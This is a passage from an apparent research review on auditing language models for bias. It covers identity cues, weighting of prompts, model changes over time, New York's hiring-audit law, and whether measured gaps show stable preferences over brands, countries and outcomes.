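The choice of cue also affected which race seemed to have an advantage. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with 95 percent intervals that did not overlap. Chance might produce an occasional reversal among so many pairs of cues, but it is unlikely to produce one in eight of nine combinations. Gender gaps also reversed in this way in eight of the nine.

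Tonneau and colleagues estimate that an audit with only one cue would get the direction of the racial gap wrong 32.4 percent of the time. They count a direction as wrong if it differs from the one most cues give, but the majority may not be right. Names may also have too much weight in that majority, because the researchers used three lists of names that gave nearly identical results.

The results disagree partly because some cues are much weaker than others. When the researchers asked the models to guess the user's race, Llama and GPT-5.2 identified more than 99 percent of Black users from an explicit label, between 5 and 36 percent from names, depending on the model and the list of names, and fewer than 2 percent from previous conversations. An audit that uses names and finds no gap may therefore have tested a cue that the model mostly missed, though a model's guess is only indirect evidence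 of what influenced its advice.

Cues to a user's identity also change other features of the prompt. OLMo never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers differed more between the two dialects than the other models' answers did. The prompt's reading level helped predict the answers in all nine combinations of model and topic. OLMo may have been responding to grammar and vocabulary without connecting them to race, but users of the two dialects would still get different advice.

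Different cues for the same group don't always give conflicting results. Young and Matthews indicated patients' race and sex with either a label or a name, and used two names per group to avoid mistaking the effect of one unusual name for a group effect. In their first study, no difference between patients remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons with either kind of cue. But that study could have missed differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, so it is weak evidence that the two cues are equivalent.

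Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue, along with the range, instead of a single average. A nationality audit would need to report separate results for the phrase "a person from China", a Chinese name and a question in Chinese, because opposite effects would cancel in the average.

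## Whom does the result describe when there are no applicants?

The average gap in an audit of a language model describes the prompts the auditor chose and the version of the model that answered them. It applies to the model's users only if they send similar prompts and get the same version. Audits of employers have less of this problem because they sample real vacancies, though their averages may still differ from what job seekers experience, since real applicants don't apply evenly across vacancies. An auditor who asks a model to recommend blenders has no equivalent list to sample from.

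### The average depends on the weights

Suppose a brand name raises the recommendation rate by 10 percentage points when users want something cheap and lowers it by 5 points when they want a premium product. An auditor who writes equal numbers of both kinds of prompt will report a gap of +2.5 points. If only 20 percent of real requests are for cheap products, the average over those requests is −2 points:

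$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-5) = 2.5 \qquad\qquad 0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times (-5) = -2$$

Both figures are correct, each for its own mix of prompts. The mix to which an average is meant to apply is called the target distribution. Until the auditor declares one, "the model favours this brand" has no definite meaning. If $w_k$ is the share of requests of kind $k$ in the target distribution and $\delta_k$ is the gap for that kind, the average is

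$$\text{gap}_w = \sum_k w_k\,\delta_k$$

In the example, the average gap changes sign when one third of requests are for cheap products. An auditor who doesn't know the true share can report both gaps and this threshold, and a shop that knows its own share can then calculate its own average. If the gaps for every kind of request had the same sign, the weights would affect the size of the average but not its sign.

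Reweighting can make an estimate less precise. If each of the two gaps has a standard error of 2 points, the average has a standard error of 1.4 points with equal weights and 1.6 with weights of 20 and 80 percent. An auditor who knows the weights in advance can bring the standard error back to 1.4 by using 80 percent of the prompts for premium products.

Reweighting can't make up for requests the auditor never tested. If many users are looking for gifts and the audit has no prompts about gifts, the auditor has no gift results to reweight. The prompts within each category also have to resemble what users in that category write.

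### Real applications

Gaebler and colleagues used real teaching applications, so their audit shows how the models would rate those applicants under different names. The researchers got the applications through a public records request and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview.

The pool was unusual, since 45 percent of the applicants were Black and 67 percent were women. The school district is also racially diverse, and a model that had information about this might have been influenced by it. To check, the researchers replaced the district's name and location with those of a mostly white district in West Virginia, and found similar gaps. The pattern also persisted when they reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines. They ran these checks only on GPT-3.5, so the other seven models might have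 been more sensitive to the changes.

Gaebler and colleagues used real applications, but the decision was simulated. They wrote the models' instructions themselves, and as far as they know, the district doesn't use algorithms to evaluate applicants. They warn that their findings may not hold for other tasks or other applicants, and point out that some earlier audits found gaps in the opposite direction. They conclude that each use of a model needs its own audit.

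A brand audit could use real product listings in the same way. It would show how the model treats those products under different names, but the auditor would still need to know what shoppers ask.

### Requests from real users

The most direct source for the weights is a log of what people ask. An auditor could use a random sample of one service's shopping requests from a given period to estimate the average gap over all such requests in that period. The estimate would not describe people who use a different service, and it would count a question about toothpaste as much as one about a car unless the auditor also weighted requests by the money involved.

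Many shopping requests name no brand, so the auditor would have nothing to swap. The log could still show how often people ask for cheap or premium products, and the auditor could use those shares to weight the gaps measured with other prompts. The main obstacle is getting access to the logs, which the companies that run the services hold. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, noted that public data on how people use language models were limited and called for more data.

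Without logs, an auditor can invent users, as ChoiceEval did. The results can show whether a pattern holds across several kinds of shopper, but not how large it is for the average shopper.

Lum and colleagues instead tested tasks that people plausibly give to language models. They wanted to know whether contrived tests, which they call "trick tests", predict bias in realistic use. All their tests concerned gender stereotypes about 40 occupations. In one contrived test, the model received a fragment such as "accountant is", and the researchers compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. In the realistic tasks, the model wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be an accountant, a profile of an imaginary customer, or a short paragraph for someone learning English. The researchers then used pronouns to count how many texts were about men and how many about women.

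They applied three measures of bias to seven models from two families. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three contrived tests, but in only two of nine comparisons on the realistic tasks. Picking one of the three sizes at random would be right in three of nine on average. The results for the other family, Google's Flan-PaLM, were similar.

The study is only modest evidence that contrived tests are useless for choosing a model. It covered one kind of bias in models that are now old, and with only three or four models in each family, rankings can easily change by chance. For an auditor, the more important result may be that the realistic tasks also gave conflicting results. An auditor who tests a model on bedtime stories can't assume that the result applies to customer profiles, let alone to shopping advice.

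Lum and colleagues also chose the tasks and wrote the prompts themselves, and they acknowledge that wording taken from real users would be better. A model may also be less likely to recognize realistic prompts as an audit.

Pelosio and colleagues adapted their questions about pairs of people from an existing benchmark. Lum and colleagues give this benchmark as an example of a contrived test, and can imagine few cases in which an ordinary user would ask a model to guess which of two barely described people fits a stereotype. A low bias score on such questions is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats nationalities when it gives advice.

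### Real applicants

Records of real applications already contain the weights for an average, because the applicants decided where to apply. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company pymetrics screened all the applications between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained software on the game results of people who already did the job, and the software then either recommended each applicant or did not. These systems were not language models, but the study shows that an average can hide differences.

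Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 0.90, well above the usual warning level of 0.80. The researchers also examined each position separately, leaving out those with too few applicants who had stated their race. In 10.6 percent of these positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. For Asian applicants, the figure was 5.3 percent. Averaging by occupation also hid nearly all of these gaps, as only architecture and engineering had a ratio below 0.80, for both Black and Asian applicants.

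Bommasani and colleagues give an extreme example of the problem. A system that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still recommend men and women at equal rates overall.

The choice of weights matters even within these data. The affected positions were 10.6 percent of all positions but received 25.9 percent of applications from Black applicants. The first figure is relevant to a regulator deciding how many vacancies to investigate, and the second is closer to what Black applicants experienced. Both are incomplete because only about 40 percent of applicants stated their race.

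These figures, like the adverse impact ratios that Gaebler and colleagues calculated, show whether the software recommended one group's applicants less often, but not why. A matched-pair audit shows whether changing a cue would change the decision, but not how many people the change would affect, so an auditor who needs to know both has to collect both kinds of data.

Real applications also showed how often the same person was turned down. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent received no recommendation for any, which is more than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues found about as many repeated rejections as would be expected by chance in data from Kline and colleagues' experiment, in which many separate employers made the decisions. If many shops use the same language model, a brand that it disfavours could similarly lose out at all of them, which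 an audit of one shop's prompt would not reveal.

### Which model does the result describe?

An audit also needs a date, because companies change and withdraw their models. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated an audit over 13 months to see whether its results held. Language models from five companies played an investor who reads a short pitch for a new business and decides whether and how much to invest. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Each run covered 216 combinations of name and university, with 25 answers for each. The study took 248,400 calls in total, made in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

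Names signalled gender and one of six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma. Each of three countries had one elite university and one other: Harvard and the University of Utah, Oxford and the University of Sussex, and Tsinghua and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. The table shows its results as differences in average investment, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. The baseline is non-elite universities in the first row and White American names in the others.

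| Attribute of founder | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

In 2025, the model invested more in founders from all five other groups than in founders with White American names. A year later, only the advantage for Roma names was still clearly above zero. The advantage of an elite university fell from roughly 17,000 to 13,000 euros. The disadvantage of studying in China instead of the United States shrank from 0.24 to 0.10.

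For the six French names in the study, the loss of the advantage is too large to be sampling noise (p < 0.001 after correction). The evidence that this holds for French names in general is weaker (p = 0.13), because six names are a small sample and may be unusual. In the tests that generalize beyond the names studied, no single change was significant, but the nine effects were jointly significant (p = 0.005).

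The origin results need particular caution. ChatGPT generated the names, and Facchini did not check which origins people or models associate with them. Removing a single name could reverse some of the smaller origin gaps.

The prompts were identical in both years, so they can't explain the difference. Facchini can't identify the cause, because the 2025 records don't show which model answered. OpenAI may have changed how it runs gpt-4.1 or replaced the model behind the name.

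Ordinary variation between runs is another possibility. When Facchini repeated the audit of gpt-4.1 after five weeks, no effect had changed detectably. The one-year changes for French names and elite universities were at least four times as large as the five-week changes, but those for Latinx and Kurdish names were not much larger. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did change within five weeks, with its elite-university effect rising from 0.71 to 0.88 though the model's name stayed the same. With only one repeat per model, nobody can tell whether that change was lasting or temporary.

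### Successor models

Google and Mistral had retired their 2025 models by June 2026, and the service through which Facchini used DeepSeek's model had withdrawn it. Facchini therefore compared each original model, including OpenAI's gpt-4.1, with a newer one from the same company. All four newer models differed from their predecessors in a joint test of all nine effects. Only the two OpenAI models were tested on the same day, so the other three comparisons may also reflect other changes during the year between tests.

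DeepSeek's successor shows why an auditor can't simply update the old figure. The original model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and the successor funded them 33 points more often. Among funded founders, the elite-university advantage in the amount received fell from about 30,000 to 9,000 euros. An auditor who checked only these amounts would have concluded that the advantage had shrunk, when it had mostly moved to the decision whether to invest.

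Between Mistral and its successor, the elite-university effect fell from about 24,000 to 20,000 euros but rose from 0.23 to 0.51 standard deviations. It rose in standard deviations because the successor's amounts varied much less.

The direction of the education effect was much more stable than its size. With the original pitch, founders from elite universities did better in all 16 runs. In October 2026, Facchini gave six models six pitches for different kinds of business, and the effect was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations. Facchini concludes that the whole class of models shares this preference, perhaps because they learned from similar data, but that any measured size applies only to the model and date tested. An elite degree may be a legitimate reason to invest, and Facchini doesn't claim that the preference is unfair.

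That conclusion doesn't extend to origin, because the results for gpt-4.1 give little reason to expect an origin gap to keep even its direction from one year to the next. The size of the education effect also varied with the pitch. Within models where the effect was always positive, it varied by a factor of up to 2.7. Anyone reporting an average over pitches therefore needs to specify the distribution of pitches it is meant to represent, as well as a date.

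### Audits that are valid for a year

Some employers rely on an audit for a year because the law allows it. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) prohibits employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless the tool has had a bias audit "no more than one year prior" to its use. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which began enforcing the law in July 2023, states in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that employers must notify candidates too. These rules are still in force. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, lists planned changes to the chapter that contains them, but none concerns hiring tools.

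The law requires audits to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, according to *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws. It doesn't require a matched-pair experiment. A tool that favoured graduates of elite universities, or applicants from one country, could pass such an audit if these ratios were close to 1. Employers also don't have to act on a bad result, as JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes.

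The required ratios can also describe the wrong jobs. Bommasani and colleagues note that in one example from the city's guidance, a vendor supplies data from several employers, and the sample calculation appears to combine the data. An employer could then rely on a ratio that is acceptable on average but poor for the position it wants to fill. The researchers recommend calculating the ratio for each position.

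Facchini's results suggest that a year is too long to rely on an audit of a tool built on another company's language model. The study concerned investment, which the law does not cover, so it is not direct evidence about hiring tools. But an employer who had audited a tool based on gpt-4.1 in September 2025 could have used that audit until September 2026, by which time the model's answers in the investment test had changed. A tool based on the Google or Mistral model would have needed a new model after less than nine months. The law's time limit depends only on the calendar. Whether a tool with a new model still counts as the audited tool is a separate legal question.

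Enforcement has been weak in any case. Gaebler and colleagues cite a count of only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months, and note that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025.

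Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes, but employers can do this only if they find out about the change. None of the companies in the study promises a year's notice before withdrawing a model. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months for generally available models, but each gave three months for the model in the study. Changes to a model that keeps its name are harder to notice. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to a newer model, gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced this in a changelog, but the model's responses did not indicate the switch.

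## Does a measured gap show a preference?

A gap in a model's outputs between matched inputs shows that the output depends on the cue. Calling the gap a preference or a bias requires further evidence, and that evidence is mixed. Models choose between outcomes very consistently when researchers ask the same kind of question, but a different task or answer format can change both the ranking of the options and the distance between them.

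### Dependence, preference and bias

Suppose a model recommends a kettle 70 percent of the time under one brand name and 60 percent under another. With enough draws, this gap shows that how often the model recommends the kettle depends on the brand name, at least for the prompts in the audit. It does not show why the name matters.

A preference is a ranking that holds across contexts. To establish one, an auditor must show that the model ranks the same brand higher in ratings, in direct choices and across different tasks. The choices should also be transitive, so a model that picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C. A ranking estimated from some of the choices should predict the others.

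A bias is an unjustified dependence of the model's output on an attribute such as brand or nationality. Running more prompts can't show whether a dependence is justified, because that requires a standard from outside the audit, such as data on how often each company's kettles fail, the correct answer to a legal question, or a rule that makes the attribute irrelevant. The auditor also has to decide whether the model could reasonably treat the cue as evidence of something else.

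A model can be biased without having a preference. DeepSeek's rating of a statement on Taiwan fell from 85 to 0 percent when the prompt identified the author as Chinese, which is hard to defend even if DeepSeek has no general ranking of nationalities. Some preferences also aren't biases. Few people would object to a model that always recommends the safer of two car seats.

### Why a choice rate does not measure strength

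Economists often describe choices with a logit model, which has the same form as the temperature formula for two options:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v/s}}$$

Here $v$ is how much more the model values $A$ than $B$, and $s$ is the noise scale, which covers everything that makes its choices inconsistent. If $v$ is 0.05 and $s$ is 0.1, the model picks $A$ 62 percent of the time. If $s$ is 0.01, it picks $A$ 99 percent of the time, although it values $A$ no more than before. It would also pick $A$ 99 percent of the time if $v$ were 0.5 and $s$ were 0.1.

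The choice rate therefore depends only on the ratio $v/s$. If one model picks a brand 99 percent of the time and another picks it 62 percent of the time, the first may have a stronger preference or may just be more consistent.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) examines a harder version of this problem in games where players share a resource. A model that takes too much may be selfish, or it may plan badly. The paper therefore estimates the model's values together with its tendencies to ignore later rounds, repeat its last move or choose at random. This joint estimate predicted new choices better than one that assumed perfect planning.

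### When a difference in spread looks like discrimination

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a related objection to employment audits in 1993. Suppose an employer interviews everyone whose estimated ability is above a pass mark, and uses the same mark for two groups. Both groups have an average ability of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in one group and 2 in the other.

| Pass mark | Pass rate, standard deviation 1 | Pass rate, standard deviation 2 |
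|---|---|---|
| +1 | 16% | 31% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 84% | 69% |

The more varied group has more unusually able people and more unusually weak ones, so more of its members pass when the pass mark is high and more fail when it is low. Sending weak résumés has the same effect as raising the pass mark, so an audit could find a gap in either direction depending on how good its résumés were. Heckman (1998) concluded in *Detecting Discrimination* that audits can find discrimination where there is none and miss it where it exists.

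Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, offers a correction that works when the audit includes résumés of different quality. Let $X$ be the quality of the résumé, $\beta$ its effect, $c$ the pass mark and $\gamma$ any penalty for being Black. If $\sigma$ is the spread among Black applicants relative to white ones, the callback rates are

$$\Phi(\beta X - c)\ \text{ for white applicants}, \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta X+\gamma-c}{\sigma}\right)\ \text{ for Black applicants}$$

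where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If every résumé has the same quality, a gap could come from either $\gamma$ or $\sigma$. If quality varies, the auditor can see that it has an effect of $\beta$ in one group and $\beta/\sigma$ in the other. Dividing one by the other gives $\sigma$, and $\gamma$ follows.

The table shows why this works. Improving every applicant by one point has the same effect as lowering the pass mark from +1 to 0. The pass rate rises by 34 percentage points in the less varied group and by 19 in the more varied one, which closes the gap.

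The correction assumes that a given qualification is worth the same in both groups. This assumption fails if employers value a diploma less on a Black applicant's résumé. Neumark partially tests it by comparing several qualifications. If the groups differ only in spread, the effects of experience, honours and language skills should all shrink by the same factor.

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, better résumés helped Black names less than white names, which would fit a wider spread among Black applicants. Callback rates were below 10 percent, so employers in effect set a high pass mark, and a wider spread would have raised the callback rate for Black names. On this reading, the measured gap understates discrimination. Neumark (2010) reported in an earlier draft that the correction strengthened the evidence of discrimination.

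Results from other experiments were less robust to the correction. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied it to ten studies. The rental housing findings remained, but just over half of the job estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Loss of significance is the least worrying of these outcomes, because estimating the extra quantity $\sigma$ usually makes the results less precise.

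Neumark wrote about employers and landlords, so the critique applies to language models only by analogy, and the analogy only partly holds. Neumark notes that employers who see identical applications should all make the same decision, so the critique needs some source of randomness, such as differences between firms. In a language model, sampling provides randomness. The temperature is the same for both cues, but if a model reasons before answering, its conclusions might vary more for an unfamiliar brand than for a famous one. It could then recommend the two at different rates even if its conclusions about them were equally favorable on average.

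An auditor can check whether the spread differs between cues by collecting many ratings under each. If the averages are equal and the distributions are symmetric, a difference in spread can't produce a gap in a choice between two products, because each would still win half the time. In a list of ten, a product with twice the spread of the others would win about 24 percent of the time instead of 10. However large its spread, it could never win more than half the time, because it would have to beat every rival and it beats any given one only half the time. Differences in spread therefore can't explain the unanimous results that Chu and Hou found in their lists of ten.

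### What would cancel a brand's advantage?

To measure strength, the auditor can give the favoured product a disadvantage and increase it until the model chooses each product half the time. Suppose the brand name adds $b$ to the product's value and each extra dollar in price subtracts $k$. With a price difference of $d$ dollars, the probability of choosing the brand is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b-kd)/s}}$$

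This probability equals one half when $d = b/k$, regardless of the noise scale. If $b$ is 0.05 and $k$ is 0.01, the brand name is worth 5 dollars for both models, even though one chose it 62 percent of the time at equal prices and the other chose it 99 percent of the time.

Chu and Hou's threshold of 0.075 stars is a measure of this kind, and so is the price increase that Buecheler and colleagues used to offset a serial number. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) also uses a model's choices to infer what it would pay. But a break-even point doesn't always exist. In Chu and Hou's tests, Claude chose the invented brands less than half the time, however high their ratings. The paper on paying for a view also cites research that found irregular boundaries when models traded money against comfort, so a model may not switch from one option to the other at a single price.

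The break-even price also depends on the situation. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) offered models a premium product and varied the reason for buying and the payment method. Models chose the premium product about three and a half times as often when the purchase was described as a special treat instead of a normal purchase. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account produced an increase of only 36 percent. People also spend more freely on treats, so this isn't irrational, but a brand's break-even price may differ between a model buying a gift and one buying office supplies.

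### The brand a model names and the brand it picks

Audits that count mentions may be measuring fame. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product and service, from soda to cloud providers. The models had to name, choose or recommend a brand and reply with only its name. In another version, Parikh asked for a recommendation and added "Which one would you pick?"

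| Task | Answers that match the brand the same model usually names | Categories (out of 42) where the models' top answer differs from the top named brand |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a brand | 89% | 0 |
| Choosing a brand | 73% | 6 |
| Recommending a brand | 57% | 16 |
| Picking one after recommending | 31% | 26 |

The models usually named the market leader but often picked a smaller or more specialized brand. For example, they named Nike for running shoes but picked Brooks, and named Chrome for browsers but picked Firefox. When a model's list of suggestions included the brand it usually named, the model picked that brand 37 percent of the time, not much more than the 30 percent expected from a random draw. AI assistants were a special case, with Anthropic's models recommending Claude in 92 percent of their answers, compared with 15 percent for models from other companies.

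Naming a brand and picking one are different tasks, so a model that names Nike and picks Brooks isn't contradicting itself. Differences between recommending and picking are harder to reconcile with a fixed preference. In 16 of the 26 categories, the models' top recommendation was not their top pick. They recommended Lenovo laptops but picked Apple, and recommended Mastodon as a social network but picked Reddit. The reply format probably explains some of this, since dropping the instruction to reply with one name changed the top recommendation in 31 percent of categories. Rewording the request had less effect, leaving the top recommendation unchanged in at least 34 of 39 categories in a test with 14 of the models.

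Parikh also looked for when in training the picks change, using three open models whose developer released a copy after each stage. A model first learns to predict text (pretraining), then to imitate example answers (fine-tuning). Next it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (preference training), and finally from rewards for its own answers (reinforcement learning).

Parikh gave each copy a list of three brands and measured the probability that it would pick the panel's choice over the famous name. Fine-tuning had little effect on this probability. Preference training raised it by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points in the three models, and all three 90 percent intervals excluded zero. It stayed about the same after reinforcement learning.

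The preference data contained almost no relevant examples. In 260,000 pairs used for one family of models, the better answer recommended the panel's pick only three times. Preference training also changed choices unrelated to brands. One model's probability of choosing pesto when asked to pick a sauce rose from 5 percent after pretraining to 67 percent after preference training. The models may therefore have learned a general preference for certain kinds of answers rather than for particular companies.

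Parikh suspects that this taste comes from the models that judged which answers were better, but the evidence is weak. GPT-4o rated the answers for one of the three models, and preference training moved that model's picks 8 points towards GPT-4o's own, though Parikh had to measure GPT-4o's picks with a later version than the one that did the rating. A similar test on the other two models, which had no single judge, found no clear shift.

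All three models came from the same laboratory and had similar training, so other companies' models may have acquired their picks differently. It is also unclear when one of the models acquired its picks, because its token probabilities changed during preference training, but the picks in the answers Parikh sampled barely changed until reinforcement learning. The prompts were short and gave no information about the user. Because the products were not matched, the models may pick Brooks simply because runners who write about shoes think well of it.

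### The case for stable preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models have coherent values. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and made them choose one. They asked about each pair in both orders and then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would account for the choices. In their version, the utility of outcome $x$ varies around an average $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$, so that

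$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

If the choices were arbitrary, no set of utilities would predict them well. Random choices among three outcomes would form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) a quarter of the time. The largest models' choices formed cycles less than 1 percent of the time. Utilities fitted to some choices also predicted other choices, and these predictions were more accurate for more capable models.

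The rankings changed little when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put long software logs before them. The rankings also partly matched the models' free answers. On questions such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

The best-known result is a set of exchange rates between lives in different countries. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving $N$ lives:

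$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life.

Exchange rates can make a small difference between countries look large. If two countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate is $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$. Halving $a$ would turn a rate of 10 into 100 without changing the difference between the countries, $b_1-b_2$. A high exchange rate may therefore mean that the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices.

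### The case for instability

Khan and colleagues re-examined this result and found that GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of countries when given that option. They calculated average ratings instead of exchange rates, so they didn't repeat the original analysis exactly. They argue more broadly that models' answers to questions about values depend heavily on how researchers ask them.

One study gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the presentation, either by reversing the order of the answers or by asking for an answer's number instead of its text. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation across countries' average answers. Such a survey could therefore match a model with a particular country because of how the answers were presented.

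In a second test, the models judged cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models to give reasons first significantly changed their ratings on three of six cultural dimensions, as did casting them as a career coach or job applicant instead of a hiring manager. Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in some circumstances and do not consider such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

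The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues changed the wording, language and labels but always forced a choice, while Khan and colleagues changed which answers the model could give. A model might rank countries consistently when forced to choose, but decline to choose when it can because the differences are too small to matter. Transitive choices don't show that the differences matter either, since a model that broke every tie alphabetically would also choose transitively.

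### What happens when the task changes?

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rankings hold when the question is part of a larger task. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" and which is more democratic. The researchers compared every pair of tasks for each model and question, and the choices differed significantly in 37 percent of cases. For one of the models, they also found that rewording the prompts produced significant differences in 10 percent of cases and changing the temperature did so in 5 percent, which is about the rate of false alarms expected from such a test.

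All five models ranked poorer countries higher relative to richer ones when writing a video script than when they had no task. A question with no context, which many audits use as a baseline, is therefore not neutral.

A second experiment repeated the work on utilities with 50 outcomes. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between tasks (the average rank correlation was 0.96), but the trade-offs were less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one task as in another. Some of this difference is sampling noise, because the researchers compared the largest of five estimates with the smallest. The experiment supports the claim that models rank very different outcomes consistently, but it still gives reason to doubt any single exchange rate between outcomes.

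A model writing a Reddit post may also be giving the opinion it predicts a Reddit user would give. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate this from a change in the model's own ranking. The distinction matters for theories of what models value, but a company whose brand does worse in video scripts loses out either way.

### Do the rankings predict behaviour?

People usually work harder for what they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models do too. They fitted utilities to the models' choices about countries, religions, animals and policies, and the utilities predicted 94 percent of new choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts. The researchers told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which was either high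 or low in that model's ranking.

Judges who didn't know about the promise compared the results. Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, with an interval from 48.7 to 53.6, so the incentive had little or no effect. Urging the models to try hard produced a win rate of 76.8 percent, so they were able to do better work. When the prize would fund something harmful, the work got worse.

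Other evidence suggests that models do have preferences. *Value Leakage* reports that models' persistence in a long task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, so that each choice had a consequence. The models showed stable tendencies, such as choosing to explain a concept over giving relationship advice, and these were stronger and more coherent in more capable models.

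These results are compatible if a preference can affect what a model chooses without affecting how well it works. For a shopping assistant, the choice is the behaviour that matters, so a preference for one brand could reduce a competitor's sales even if the assistant would never work harder for the brand it prefers.

But choices in one setting may not predict choices in another. Abels and colleagues gave models standard tests of concern for other people, fairness and the environment. The results did not consistently predict how the same models played three games in which these aims conflicted. Estimates from one game predicted behaviour in the other two better. If the same is true of brands, a model's choices in one realistic shopping task will predict its choices in another better than its answers to direct questions about which brand it prefers do.

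## How can an audit be designed to support a specific conclusion?

An audit can support a specific conclusion if it separately varies each factor that could explain the result, and if the auditor decides beforehand which results would count as evidence for that conclusion. Suppose the question is whether a shopping assistant favours known brands, domestic products or both. Comparing two real brands usually can't answer this, because they differ in both fame and country.

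### Crossing brand with origin

The auditor writes one description of a kettle and labels it four ways, combining a known or invented brand name with manufacture in the user's own country or abroad. In each request, the assistant chooses between this kettle and a rival whose description never changes. The table shows the share of requests in which it picks the labelled kettle, using numbers invented for illustration.

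| | Made at home | Made abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Known brand | 70% | 62% |
| Invented brand | 50% | 36% |

The brand effect compares the two rows, and the origin effect compares the two columns:

$$\text{brand} = \frac{70+62}{2} - \frac{50+36}{2} = 23 \text{ points}$$

$$\text{origin} = \frac{70+50}{2} - \frac{62+36}{2} = 11 \text{ points}$$

The interaction measures how much the origin effect depends on the brand. Home manufacture adds 14 points for the invented brand and 8 for the known one, so the interaction is 6 points. Dafoe and colleagues would predict this larger effect for an unfamiliar brand.

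With a single pair of brands, the auditor could not have separated these effects. A known domestic brand beats an invented foreign one by 34 points, which is the sum of the brand and origin effects. The auditor could report that gap as a preference for either known brands or domestic ones. A known foreign brand beats an invented domestic one by only 12 points, because the origin effect is subtracted from the brand effect. The audit by Rienecker and colleagues has this problem because it paired each brand only with its own region.

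The auditor also has to define "home". If every user lives in Germany, a preference for domestic kettles looks the same as a preference for German ones. Half the prompts could therefore describe a user in Portugal, and both halves could include kettles labelled as made in each country. All the prompts should be in the same language. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) reports that a model named a local supplier in every run when asked in the local language, whereas global suppliers dominated its answers in English. The known brand should plausibly manufacture in both countries, because a label that contradicts what the model has learned about the brand could itself affect the results.

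### A real experiment with swapped names

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, tested for that kind of mismatch. They gave four models 24 Italian shopping questions, each with five real product pages to rank. On one page, they changed only the brand and product names. The page ranked 0.44 positions higher under its true names than under invented ones. Of that gain, 0.14 positions came from the product name and 0.30 from the brand name.

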